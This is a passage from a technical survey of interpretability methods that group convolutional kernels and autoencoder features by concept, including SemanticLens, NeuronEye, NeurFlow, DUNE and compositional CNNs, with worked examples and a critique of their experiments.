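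Participants rated how easy it was to see a common theme in a kernel's images, as a judgement of clarity, and counted the themes, as a judgement of polysemanticity. Both judgements correlated well with the computed scores. The polysemanticity measure matched people's judgements of polysemanticity better than low clarity did, which makes sense because a kernel's images can be confusing without falling into two separate themes.

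These results support using the vectors to compare kernels. But the study doesn't establish where the boundaries between groups should be, because each odd-one-out question used a random pair of kernels. NeuroCartography's test with random intruders has the same limitation.

### Groups based on a list of labels

With CLIP as the foundation model, SemanticLens can also compare a kernel's vector with the vectors of words. Dreyer and colleagues give each kernel the best-matching label from a list if it matches better than an empty text. Kernels with the same label then form a group. NeSyFOLD-G forms its groups first and then names them using hand-drawn outlines of objects.

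Grouping by label requires no similarity threshold between kernels, but the groups depend on the user's list of labels. A list with only "dog" puts all dog kernels in one group, while a list with several breeds or types of fur splits them up. Kernels that match nothing on the list are left ungrouped. In a ResNet50, these included kernels for palm trees and watermarks, which the network used as evidence for "ox". Someone checking the network would want to know about both, but Dreyer and colleagues found them only by inspecting the ungrouped kernels by hand.

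After grouping the kernels, SemanticLens uses relevance scores to draw a graph of how the groups contribute to a class. For "ox", the graph includes a group for wheels, presumably because many training photographs show ox-carts. A graph of single kernels would contain the same information but be much harder to read.

### Using groups to steer a model

*NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the groups to improve a model's answers rather than to inform human readers. It works on vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. These models have no kernels with clear meanings, so *NeuronEye* first trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's internal values as a much longer list of units. Only 32 of these units are active for any patch of the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the list has about 115,000 units.

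Yan and colleagues discard units that are active on fewer than three images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives each remaining unit a short label based on its top patches, and a text model turns the labels into vectors. Hierarchical clustering then divides the units into 64 clusters, with names such as "Human" and "Apparel". The clusters average up to 1,800 units each, so they are broad categories rather than sets of near-duplicates.

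For each question, a small added network selects the five most relevant clusters. The system finds the patches where those clusters are most active and strengthens the corresponding information in the model. This raised Qwen's accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, from 78.5% to 81.6%. Most of the gain came from questions about distance, where accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.7%.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the grouping mattered. When they assigned units to clusters at random, accuracy was 78.6%, almost the same as without the system, though this test also left out a later step that contributes 0.7 points to the full result. With 32 or 128 meaningful clusters instead of 64, accuracy was just over 80%, so the number of clusters matters much less than whether they are coherent.

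This is good evidence that the clusters capture something useful, and it doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the pictures. It doesn't show that grouping by labels is better than grouping by activations, because Yan and colleagues compared it only with random groups. Their training procedure also favours clusters with clear names, because it uses a language model to choose clusters for each training question from their descriptions, which could hardly work for a random collection of units.

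The benefits vary by model and type of image. On another model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, accuracy rose by 12.1 points on questions about spatial relations but fell by 8.3 points on counting. On medical images, Qwen's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.1%. Yan and colleagues attribute this drop to building the units and clusters from everyday photographs.

### What the second model misses

A group can reflect only the distinctions that the second model makes. Dreyer and colleagues warn that SemanticLens will be less reliable if the foundation model represents the subject poorly or has learned spurious associations. For their skin-cancer network, they used a version of CLIP trained on images of skin. If no suitable model exists, they suggest using the network under study, as VisCUIT does in adapted form. But a network that confuses two things may also place their images close together, and the groups would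 then hide the confusion.

Descriptions in words lose more information than image vectors do. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably can't detect purely visual properties such as contrast or spatial layout, which are common in early layers. For one kernel that appeared to detect animal ears, the method described resting animals instead. It tends to give kernels with no clear theme vague descriptions such as "patterned items", so two unrelated kernels could be grouped together just because neither has a good description.

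Research on biological vision gives a rough idea of how much information is lost when images are described in words. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) compares the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex with vectors from images and from text. In V4, an intermediate visual area, the correlation was 0.52 for images and 0.36 for text. In V1, the first cortical visual area, it was 0.62 for images, 0.51 for text, and only 0.23 for short descriptions of what a neuron responds to. Kernels differ from biological neurons, but early layers of a CNN also detect edges and textures that are hard to put into words.

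An accurate description of a kernel's top images can still misdescribe the kernel, because it may name something that only appears alongside what the kernel detects. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes a method that does not use top images. The method gives a vision-language model a blank white image, artificially activates one feature in the part that processes images, and prompts the model to describe the image. Any concept in the description should then come from the feature rather than from the background of a photograph. These descriptions could also be used to group kernels.

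### Similar descriptions, different roles

Even perfect descriptions would leave out how the network uses a kernel. Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet50 for kernels related to "person". One of the two best matches responded to hijabs and the other to dark skin, and the network used the dark-skin kernel as evidence for "steel drum". Merging the two under "person" would produce a coherent group but hide a possible source of unfair classifications.

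The role of a concept can also differ between networks. In one ResNet50, a kernel for a mop-like texture helps to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. In a more extensively trained version, a separate kernel helps to recognise only the Komondor. The two kernels' top images could look much alike, so comparing the networks by meaning might treat the kernels as equivalent.

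One way to catch such cases is to compute each kernel's relevance score for every class and split any group whose members have very different scores. Dreyer and colleagues already compute these scores, but they use them to select the kernels that matter for a class and to trace connections between groups, not to form the groups.

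## NeurFlow: grouping kernels that respond to several things

Most grouping methods give each pair of kernels a single similarity score. That works badly for polysemantic kernels, because the score depends on which of a kernel's concepts dominates its top images. *NeurFlow* (ICLR 2025) describes a method that splits each kernel's top images by concept and then groups the parts.

### Why one score is not enough

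Suppose kernel M responds to both cats and cars, and six of its top ten images show cats while four show cars. The similarity between M's feature maps and those of a pure cat kernel is 0.95 on the cat images and 0.1 on the car images. The average is (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.1)/10 = 0.61, so at a threshold of 0.8 NeSyFOLD-G leaves the cat kernel out of M's group despite their high similarity on cat images. The table shows how the averages change with the mix of images, assuming that a pure car kernel matches M as well on cars as the cat kernel does on cats.

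| Cat images in M's top ten | Similarity to cat kernel | Similarity to car kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

M's group includes the cat kernel only if at least nine of the ten images show cats, which depends on the dataset as well as on M. If M responds equally strongly to cats and cars, its top ten will include about six cats when the dataset has 600 cats and 400 cars, and about nine when it has 900 cats and 100 cars, so the same kernel would have a different group.

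NeSyFOLD-G avoids part of the problem because it also builds a group for the cat kernel, whose top images all show cats. M joins that group with a score of 0.95. CRP averages the scores from both directions, which gives (0.61 + 0.95)/2 = 0.78, just too low for a threshold of 0.8.

### Splitting a kernel's top images

O'Mahony and colleagues sort a kernel's top images by concept. They worked with a layer of 2,048 kernels near the end of Inception V3, using this procedure:

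1. Find the 100 images on which the kernel's average activation is highest.
2. Describe each image by the average activations of all 2,048 kernels, and measure the distance between every two descriptions.
3. Merge the images by agglomerative clustering until the next merge would exceed a distance threshold.
4. Run k-means with the resulting number of clusters, then discard outliers and any cluster with fewer than five images.
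5. Average the descriptions in each remaining cluster and scale the result to length 1.

Each cluster gives one "concept vector", a direction in the space of the layer's activations. The dot product of this vector with a new image's description measures how strongly the image shows the concept. Kernel 35 has one concept vector for apples and another for sports scenes.

O'Mahony and colleagues set the distance threshold in step 3 at 15, and their clustering diagrams show how other values would change the number of concepts.

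| Threshold | Kernel 1 | Kernel 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Scuba divers; other underwater scenes | Apples; sports; nets |
| 20 | All underwater scenes | Apples; sports |
| 30 | All underwater scenes | One mixed cluster |

At a threshold of 15, the nets form a cluster of only three images, which step 4 discards. A threshold of 20 splits kernel 35 but not kernel 1, which probably matches how most people would judge them.

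Even so, one threshold may not suit every kernel, because the distance at which two clusters merge depends on their sizes as well as on how different they are. O'Mahony and colleagues used Ward linkage, which merges the two clusters that add least to the spread within clusters. In standard software, the Ward distance between clusters of $m$ and $n$ images is

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{2mn}{m+n}}\;D$$

where $D$ is the distance between their centres. At a threshold of 15, two clusters of 50 images stay separate if their centres are more than 2.1 apart. A cluster of three images stays separate from one of 97 only if the centres are more than 6.2 apart. A concept with few top images must therefore be about three times as different to count as separate.

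The clusters also look cleaner because the method discards images that don't fit. It kept only 52 of kernel 35's top 100 images.

Another difficulty is that a layer's activations also reflect things in an image that the kernel ignores. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a kernel that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top images also contain airplanes and others contain boats, so their activations can differ greatly even though the kernel responds to the same thing in all of them. PURE instead compares how much each kernel in the preceding layer contributed to the response. An airplane then affects the comparison only if it helped to activate the kernel.

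Dreyer and colleagues compared the two approaches on three ResNets, splitting each kernel's top 100 images into two to five clusters. They used CLIP to measure how far apart the images were within and between clusters. Contributions separated the images better than activations in every network and for every number of clusters. In a ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 kernels they examined looked clearly polysemantic. O'Mahony and colleagues found a larger share, but they used a different network and a looser criterion.

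CLIP is an imperfect way to judge such splits. One kernel in the PURE study seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, although the network may be detecting a single feature.

### How NeurFlow forms groups

NeurFlow explains one class, such as "bee", at a time. It cuts images that the network assigns to that class into about 2,500 overlapping patches, at 100%, 50% and 25% of the original dimensions. A kernel's top patches are the 50 that activate it most. Small patches contain fewer irrelevant objects than whole photographs, which should reduce the problem of the airplanes and boats.

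Most kernels matter little to any one class, so NeurFlow works backwards from the class's output and keeps only the most important kernels in each layer, which the paper calls "core concept neurons". For a given unit, the ideal set would be the 16 kernels in the preceding layer whose removal most changes the unit's top patches. But there are about 4 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 16 kernels from 2,048, so NeurFlow ranks the kernels by integrated gradients instead.

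This method multiplies a kernel's activation, $x$, by the average slope of the upper unit's output, $y$, as the activation rises from 0 to $x$:

$$T=x\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left.\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right|_{\frac{n}{N}x}$$

Suppose the upper unit outputs ReLU(x − 2) and the kernel's activation x is 6. The slope is 0 when x is below 2 and 1 when x is above 2, so its average from 0 to 6 is 2/3. The score is 6 × 2/3 = 4, which equals the unit's output. Using only the slope at x = 6 would give 6, overstating the kernel's contribution. NeurFlow adds up the scores over all positions and all 50 of the upper unit's top patches, then keeps the 16 kernels whose totals have the largest absolute values.

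NeurFlow next splits each core neuron's top patches into clusters, which it calls "semantic groups". It represents each patch by the average activations of the kernels in the preceding layer, then applies agglomerative clustering.

To group the kernels, NeurFlow averages the activations over each semantic group, this time using the layer that contains the kernels. It then clusters these averages across all the core neurons. Two kernels share a group if at least one semantic group from each falls in the same cluster. A polysemantic kernel can therefore belong to several groups.

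Suppose cat patches activate the cat kernel at 9, the car kernel at 0 and kernel M at 8, while car patches activate the cat kernel at 0, the car kernel at 9 and kernel M at 8.

| Patches | Average activations | Distance from the cat kernel's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Cat kernel's | (9, 0, 8) | 0 |
| Car kernel's | (0, 9, 8) | 12.7 |
| M's, unsplit (60% cats) | (5.4, 3.6, 8) | 5.1 |
| M's cats only | (9, 0, 8) | 0 |
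| M's cars only | (0, 9, 8) | 12.7 |

Before M is split, it lies somewhere between the other two kernels. After splitting, its cat patches match the cat kernel's exactly and its car patches match the car kernel's, so M joins both groups regardless of its ratio of six cats to four cars.

Because the averages cover the whole layer, NeurFlow groups kernels whose top patches produce similar averages, even if the kernels respond to different parts of those patches. A kernel that responds to a cat's ears and one that responds to its eyes could share a group if the top patches of both show whole faces. DORA's layer-wise distance also does not account for location.

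Finally, NeurFlow links groups in neighbouring layers. For each semantic group of an upper kernel, it recalculates the scores of the core neurons below and divides each score by the sum of the scores' absolute values. It then adds up the results within each lower group. If two petal kernels score 6 and 3 and the only other core neuron scores −1, the petal kernels together have a weight of 0.9. Because NeurFlow calculates weights separately for each semantic group, a fur kernel can have a strong link to M's cat group and a weak one to its car group.

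### Choosing the number of clusters

NeurFlow uses the silhouette score instead of a distance threshold to decide how many semantic groups a kernel has. For each patch, let $a$ be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Its score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the patch is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster. NeurFlow tries every number of clusters from two up to a set maximum and keeps the one with the highest average score.

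If four patches lie at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, grouping 0 with 1 and 10 with 11 gives an average silhouette score of 0.90. Splitting 10 and 11 into separate clusters lowers the average to 0.45, because a patch alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The method therefore chooses two clusters.

The score needs at least two clusters, since $b$ is undefined with only one. NeurFlow therefore splits every kernel, including those with a single concept. For example, four patches evenly spaced at 0, 1, 2 and 3 have no natural grouping, but the method would still split them into two pairs, with a score of 0.47. Such splits may do little harm, because the two halves will often end up in the same kernel group anyway. Requiring a minimum score would avoid many of them. O'Mahony and colleagues' method uses a distance threshold instead, which can leave a kernel unsplit.

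*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) also uses the silhouette score to split the top 50 patches of kernels in a ResNet-50. Gupta and Kumar tried two to five clusters, and two or three usually worked best for the kernels they rated most polysemantic. But when they used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking of kernels had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original. They tried to correct the score for chance by rotating all the vectors together, but this leaves every distance unchanged, so it cannot show what score to expect by chance.

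Gupta and Kumar also checked the clusters of ten highly rated kernels by pasting patches into images. Replacing an image's most activating patch with another from the same cluster raised the kernel's activation, while a patch from the kernel's other cluster lowered it. This supports the distinction between the clusters, but it is odd for a polysemantic kernel, because a kernel that responds strongly to both cats and cars should stay active when a car replaces a cat.

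### Tests of single kernels

Most of the experiments in *NeurFlow* test the choice of core neurons and do not involve groups. The researchers used a ResNet-50 and a GoogLeNet, both trained on ImageNet.

One NeurFlow experiment removed a unit's core neurons and measured what share of its top patches stayed the same. A lower share means that the removed neurons mattered more. The experiment covered 50 units from ten classes, with sets of 10, 30 and 50 core neurons, and compared each set with 100 random sets of the same size. In every layer, removing core neurons changed the top patches more on average than removing random ones. The few random sets that had a larger effect than the core neurons did so by a negligible margin.

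The researchers conclude that their choice is close to optimal, but random sets are a weak baseline. Ten kernels drawn at random from 2,048 include an average of only 0.05 of the ten core neurons. Selecting the kernels with the largest connecting weights is a stronger baseline. With 16 kernels removed, the share of unchanged patches was lower for NeurFlow's choice than for this baseline by 0.082 in ResNet-50 (about four patches out of 50) and 0.013 in GoogLeNet (less than one).

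The researchers also tested whether integrated gradients predict the effect of removing kernels. For single kernels, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer tested, and nearly perfect in some layers of ResNet-50. It fell as they removed more kernels at once, up to 50. The summed scores of a large group therefore predict its importance less reliably than a single score predicts the importance of one kernel.

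NeurFlow tested fidelity on 50 classes by either keeping only the core neurons or removing only them. Keeping 16 core neurons per unit preserved accuracy much better than keeping the same number of random kernels. Results were less stable with four or eight, and increasing the number from 20 to 24 made almost no difference. Removing the core neurons in one late layer of GoogLeNet cut accuracy almost to zero, while removing random ones had little effect.

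This is good evidence that the core neurons carry most of what the network needs to recognise a class. Running images of other classes through the reduced network would be a useful further check. If the remaining kernels mostly support "bee", the network might label almost any image "bee", which would give high accuracy on bees even if it couldn't tell them apart from other things.

The choice of core neurons hardly depends on the number of top patches. With anywhere from 30 to 190 patches, on average at least 14 of the 16 core neurons were the same as with 50. But this test does not show whether the patches would still split into the same semantic groups, and Gupta and Kumar's unstable ranking suggests that they might not.

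### Removing groups to test a bias

The main test of the kernel groups concerns a suspected bias in ResNet-50. Younghyun Kim and colleagues had compared image captions with the network's answers and concluded that it associated flower petals with bees. Captions can show only a correlation, since bees and flowers often appear together. Removing the kernels that respond to petals tests whether the network relies on petals to recognize bees.

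NeurFlow found groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees in the last block of layers. To measure how strongly an image activates a group, the researchers divide each kernel's activation by its highest value in the dataset and take the geometric mean:

$$M=\left(\prod_{k\in G}\frac{A_k}{A_k^{\max}}\right)^{1/|G|}$$

The geometric mean is high only if all the kernels respond. Suppose a group contains two clock kernels and channel 1660, which responds to clocks and cauliflowers. On a cauliflower, their relative activations might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.9. The ordinary mean is 0.31, but the geometric mean is only 0.04. This is an advantage over NeSyFOLD-G's group norm, which one polysemantic kernel can raise by itself. But a single inactive kernel can make the geometric mean low even when the concept is present, so the researchers use only the five kernels closest to the group's centre.

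Most of the images that the network had misclassified as bees scored high for petals and green backgrounds. When the researchers removed all the kernels in the relevant group, the network stopped classifying the images as bees, whereas removing random kernels hardly affected the classification. Removing the petal group lowered the bee output most on images containing petals, and removing the green group lowered it most on images with green backgrounds. This supports the groups' labels as well as their importance.

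Random kernels are again a weak baseline, because most kernels contribute little to "bee". Removing the same number of other core neurons would show whether the petal group has a special role or whether removing any few core neurons changes the model's answer.

NeurFlow splits a polysemantic kernel's patches between groups, but removing a group switches off every kernel in it completely. If a kernel responds to both petals and bees, removing the petal group also removes some of the evidence for bees. The 16 core neurons in this layer have at least 32 semantic groups between them, and these are merged into only a few kernel groups, so some kernels probably belong to more than one kernel group. The experiment shows that the network relies on the kernels in the petal group, but not how much of the effect comes from their response to petals.

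The researchers also compared NeurFlow with NeuCEPT, another method for finding important kernels, on three classes. They took the 16 kernels each method chose, grouped both sets with NeurFlow's procedure, and removed the two groups that scored highest on a misclassified image. For "bald eagle" and "great white shark", removing NeuCEPT's groups had no effect on the network's confidence, while removing NeurFlow's groups, which contained fewer kernels, changed it substantially. For "bee", removing either method's groups changed the network's answer. Since both sets were grouped the same way, these results favour NeurFlow's choice of kernels but provide no evidence about its grouping procedure.

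### Automatic labels

NeurFlow uses GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, to name the groups and explain how they combine. GPT-4o receives patches from a group and describes what they have in common. It then receives patches from the most strongly linked groups in the preceding layer and matches their features with those of the first group. The researchers illustrate this with "great white shark" and judge that GPT-4o identified and matched the features correctly.

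The NeurFlow paper reports no independent human ratings. The instructions also allow the model to ignore images that don't fit the common theme, so a sensible label does not show that all of a group's patches belong together. An intruder test like those for NeuroCartography would be better evidence of coherence.

The paper does not compare groups formed with and without splitting the top patches. A straightforward comparison would give the same core neurons one average vector each and repeat the clustering. The experiments mainly support the choice of core neurons, so the case for splitting depends on the argument about polysemantic kernels.

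### Dividing the kernel itself

Removing only the petal part of a kernel requires splitting the kernel as well as its images. Hesse and colleagues split kernels this way, but only for two known classes. Features that belong to neither class appear in both halves, so their method adds a third, residual channel that restores the original activation.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits units into parts without class labels or a residual channel. It clusters the preceding layer's contributions to a unit's strongest activations, using an algorithm that infers the number of clusters. It then divides each incoming weight among the resulting parts. A weight that matters mainly for one concept goes to that concept's part, and any other weight is split equally among the parts.

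Suppose M receives input from kernels for fur, wheels and edges, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The table shows how DUNE could divide them, and the activations before ReLU on two patches.

| | Weights (fur, wheels, edges) | Cat patch, inputs (2, 0, 2) | Car patch, inputs (0, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | (3, 2, 1) | 8 | 8 |
| Cat part | (3, 0, 0.5) | 7 | 1 |
| Car part | (0, 2, 0.5) | 1 | 7 |

The parts always add up to M, so the rest of the network behaves exactly as before.

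Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on DINOv2. Three AI models compared sets of top images from different methods' units and chose the more coherent set. DUNE's parts won 67% of their comparisons, and the original units won 43%. Both gave a classification accuracy of 84.3%. Semi-NMF, an older method, won 78%, but replacing the activations with its approximation cut accuracy to 78.3%.

DUNE splits each unit separately, so parts of different units can respond to the same concept and would still need grouping. But a part that responds to only one concept could go into a single group, and removing M's cat part would leave its car part intact. So far, DUNE works only on linear layers and 1-by-1 convolutions, so it can't yet split the 3-by-3 kernels in VGG-16.

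## Compositional CNNs: training kernels to form groups

NeurFlow and DUNE work with kernels that are already trained. In *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) instead train the kernels to form groups. They divide the kernels of one late layer into a fixed number of groups, with each kernel in exactly one. Training encourages kernels to have similar feature maps within a group and different ones between groups. It uses only class labels, not outlines of object parts.

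### Comparing kernels on every training image

To decide how alike two kernels are, Shen and colleagues compare their maps on all the training images. They first average each kernel's maps over those images, position by position, and subtract this mean map from every individual map. If $A_{i,k}$ is kernel $k$'s map on image $i$ and $\bar A_k$ is its mean map, the similarity is

$$s(k,k')=1+\rho(k,k'),\qquad \rho(k,k')=\frac{\sum_i (A_{i,k}-\bar A_k)\cdot(A_{i,k'}-\bar A_{k'})}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lVert A_{i,k}-\bar A_k\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i\lVert A_{i,k'}-\bar A_{k'}\rVert^2}}$$

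The correlation $\rho$ lies between −1 and 1, so $s$ lies between 0 and 2, and an uncorrelated pair scores 1.

Subtracting each kernel's mean map removes any response that is the same on every image. Suppose two kernels respond only at the centre of the frame. Across two images, the first kernel's responses are 6 and 4, and the second's are 4 and 6. Their cosine similarity is 1 on both images. Each kernel's mean response at the centre is 5, so subtracting it leaves +1 and −1 for the first kernel and −1 and +1 for the second, which gives a correlation of −1.

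Using every image can reveal differences that don't show up in the top images. In the earlier example, kernel D had norms of 4, 4, 0 and 0 on four images, and kernel E had 20, 20, 60 and 0. NeSyFOLD-G gives E a score of 1 for D's group because it uses only D's top two images. If both kernels always respond at the same position, their correlation over all four images is −0.23.

The drawback is that weak responses on ordinary images can outweigh strong responses on a few. Suppose two kernels both have a response of 10, in the same place, on the 1% of images that show a rare object. On the other 99%, their responses in that place are spread evenly between 0 and 6, independently of each other. The kernels' top images all show the object, and their maps match perfectly on those images, but their correlation over the whole dataset is only about 0.14.

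### The grouping loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. For groups $G_1,\dots,G_K$, Shen and colleagues add this term to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{group}}=-\sum_{g=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{k\in G_g}\sum_{k'\in G_g}s(k,k')}{\sum_{k\in G_g}\sum_{\text{all }k'}s(k,k')}$$

Each fraction is the share of a group's total similarity that lies inside the group. For example, four kernels might be split into two groups, {A, B} and {C, D}. Each kernel has a similarity of 2 to itself, 1.8 to the other kernel in its group, and 1 to each kernel in the other group. The similarities inside {A, B} add up to 2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6, and adding the four similarities to C and D gives an overall total of 11.6. The share is 0.66 for each group, so the loss is −1.31. Splitting the same kernels into {A, C} and {B, D} would give a loss of −1.03.

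With five groups of equal size, the loss is −1 if all the kernels in the layer are identical. It falls to −1.67 if kernels are identical within groups and uncorrelated between them, and to −2 if the correlation between groups is instead −0.25, the lowest value that every pair of five groups can share. A kernel that resembles two groups increases the similarity between them, so the loss should also push polysemantic kernels to specialise, though Shen and colleagues don't test this separately.

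For networks that recognise several classes, they add another term, which encourages images of the same class to activate the same groups.

Unlike Elite BackProp, the method does not try to reduce the number of similar kernels. In a VGG-16 layer with 512 kernels and five groups, the average group has about 100 kernels, and training makes the kernels within each group more alike.

### Alternating between grouping and training

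The loss depends on both the network's weights and how the kernels are grouped. Shen and colleagues keep the groups fixed while they update the weights on all the training images, then keep the weights fixed and regroup the kernels once. They repeat these two steps throughout training.

Checking every possible division would be impossible, so they use spectral clustering. When the weights are fixed, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the total share of similarity that lies outside the groups:

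$$L_{\text{group}}+K=\sum_{g=1}^{K}\frac{\text{similarity between } G_g \text{ and the other groups}}{\text{total similarity of } G_g}$$

This is the normalised cut, which Jianbo Shi and Jitendra Malik proposed in 2000 for dividing images into regions. Because each group counts equally, splitting off one unusual kernel gains little. In a layer of 512 uncorrelated kernels, only 2/513 of the total similarity for a group of one would be within the group.

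Spectral clustering finds an approximate solution in three steps:

1. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$, and put the sum of each row on the diagonal of a second matrix, $D$.
2. Compute $I-D^{-1/2}SD^{-1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and take the $K$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each kernel $K$ coordinates.
3. Cluster the kernels by their coordinates, for example with k-means.

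The alternation can reinforce early mistakes. Once a kernel is in a group, the next round of training makes it more like the other members, so the next clustering is more likely to leave it there. Shen and colleagues don't report how often kernels change groups, or whether a second training run produces similar groups.

They set the number of groups by hand, using 5 for most of their single-class networks and 16 for networks with several classes and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. On CelebA, they judged from pictures that 16 groups captured more detailed patterns than 8. *PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this choice by training one group of kernels for each class, but a single "dog" group cannot separate heads from legs.

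### Do the kernels match object parts?

Shen and colleagues applied the method to VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161. Most of the networks learned to recognise a single category, such as birds or faces. The images came from CelebA, the CUB collection of birds, the Helen collection of faces, and six kinds of animal in PASCAL-Part, a collection of images with body parts outlined.

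To measure consistency, they compute the share of a kernel's active pixels that falls on each labelled part, over all the test images. Padalkar and Gupta use the same kind of share to label groups. The kernel's inconsistency is the entropy of these shares, $H=-\sum_j P_j\ln P_j$. For birds, the five regions are the head, torso, legs, tail and background. A kernel with 90% of its active pixels on heads and 10% on background scores 0.33, while one whose active pixels are spread evenly over all five regions scores 1.61. A kernel that responds only to background scores 0, the best possible score.

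The result depends on the cutoff for counting a pixel as active. A high cutoff leaves only small regions, which are more likely to fit inside one part. Shen and colleagues therefore compare networks whose kernels cover the same share of the image, counting a pixel as covered if at least 20% of the kernels are active there.

They used three baselines:

- ordinary networks of the same types;
- ordinary networks' feature maps, shuffled between images;
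- the method in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), known as ICNN, which trains each kernel separately to respond to one object part.

At equal coverage, kernels in the compositional CNNs were more consistent than those in ordinary networks and ICNNs. Kernels in the ordinary networks were barely more consistent than the shuffled maps. Shen and colleagues present these results as curves without a table of values, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. ICNN kernels respond only in small, round areas, while the compositional kernels together covered almost the whole image, including regions such as the background.

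The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping loss. Each compositional CNN started as a trained ordinary network and was then trained further. Shen and colleagues also padded the edges of images in these networks with copies of the edge values instead of zeros. They report no control with the same changes but without the grouping loss.

The test with six animal classes is also much less demanding. It uses only two regions for each class, the whole animal and its background, so a kernel that responds to whole dogs scores as well as one that responds to dogs' heads. Shen and colleagues used only six classes because more classes would leave very few kernels for each.

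### The cost in accuracy

The table gives classification accuracy in per cent, with the ordinary network first and the compositional CNN second.

| Network | PASCAL-Part, one animal | CUB birds | CelebA | PASCAL-Part, six animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 97.07 → 96.29 | 99.76 → 99.41 | – | 87.51 → 86.37 |
| VGG-16 | 98.66 → 97.12 | 99.86 → 99.27 | 90.47 → 90.70 | 89.71 → 87.51 |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77 → 96.90 | 99.81 → 98.49 | 89.60 → 89.76 | – |
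| ResNet-50 | 97.88 → 97.30 | 99.88 → 99.27 | 90.21 → 89.63 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29 → 97.52 | 99.92 → 98.83 | – | 91.28 → 91.75 |
| DenseNet-161 | 98.70 → 98.14 | 99.96 → 99.61 | – | 93.48 → 92.66 |

Accuracy fell in 16 of the 19 comparisons, by at most 2.2 percentage points. Shen and colleagues call the two kinds of network comparable, but most of these tasks are so easy that a small drop in accuracy can mean many more errors. VGG-16's error rate on single animals, for example, more than doubled, from 1.34% to 2.88%. The compositional CNNs beat ICNNs in six of eight comparisons. The largest exception was VGG-16 on six animals, where the ICNN reached 91.60%.

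### When similarity is the training target

Similar feature maps are some evidence that two kernels in an ordinary network detect the same thing, but in a compositional CNN they mainly show that the training worked, because the loss rewards similarity within groups whatever the kernels detect. Shen and colleagues found that a compositional VGG-16's feature maps looked more clustered in a t-SNE plot than an ordinary one's, as the loss would encourage. The labelled parts are better evidence because training doesn't use them.

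However, the consistency score is computed for each kernel separately, regardless of its group. If half a group's kernels responded only to heads and the other half only to torsos, every kernel would still score a perfect 0. Computing the entropy from the whole group's combined active pixels would reveal the mixture, giving a score of about 0.69 if the two halves had equally many active pixels. Shen and colleagues have released their code and trained networks, so anyone could run this test.

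In *Towards More Holistic Interpretability*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) apply a close variant of the loss to concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict human-labelled concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then use only those predictions to choose a class. Huang and colleagues average each feature map before computing the correlation, so their similarity measure ignores location, as DORA's distance does.

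A 2026 revision of the paper tests the groups themselves. It measures how strongly each kernel's activation correlates with each concept label, ignoring the sign, and assigns each group the concept with the highest average correlation across its kernels. A kernel's score is its correlation with that concept divided by its highest correlation with any concept. For example, a kernel scores 0.8 if its correlation with its group's concept is 0.4 and its highest correlation, with another concept, is 0.5. Group coherence is the average of these scores over the kernels in each group, then over groups. Coverage is the share of a concept's relevant kernels that are in its main group, averaged over concepts.

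The table compares standard concept bottleneck models and models trained with the grouping loss, using 16 groups in each. AwA2 is a collection of animal photographs. The last column gives the relative drop in classification accuracy when Huang and colleagues hid the background.

| Dataset | Group coherence | Coverage | Fall without background |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.610 → 0.858 | 0.409 → 0.443 | 44.9% → 41.5% |
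| AwA2 | 0.681 → 0.730 | 0.243 → 0.264 | 40.0% → 28.6% |
| CelebA | 0.789 → 0.789 | 0.148 → 0.206 | 41.3% → 30.4% |

The loss made groups much more coherent on CUB and slightly more coherent on AwA2, but not on CelebA. Classification accuracy did not fall on any of the three datasets. The smaller drops when the background is removed are useful evidence because the loss does not directly reward them. But every result comes from a single training run, and on CUB a different type of concept model reached a coherence of 0.759 without the grouping loss.

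High coherence can also be misleading. The measure divides by each kernel's own best correlation, so a kernel that barely responds to any concept can still score 1, and a group with only one kernel always scores 1. On CUB, coherence was 0.940 with 8 groups, 0.858 with 16, 0.860 with 32 and 0.985 with 64, while coverage fell steadily from 0.511 to 0.149. The 64 groups were probably coherent mostly because they were small, with the kernels for each concept scattered among them.

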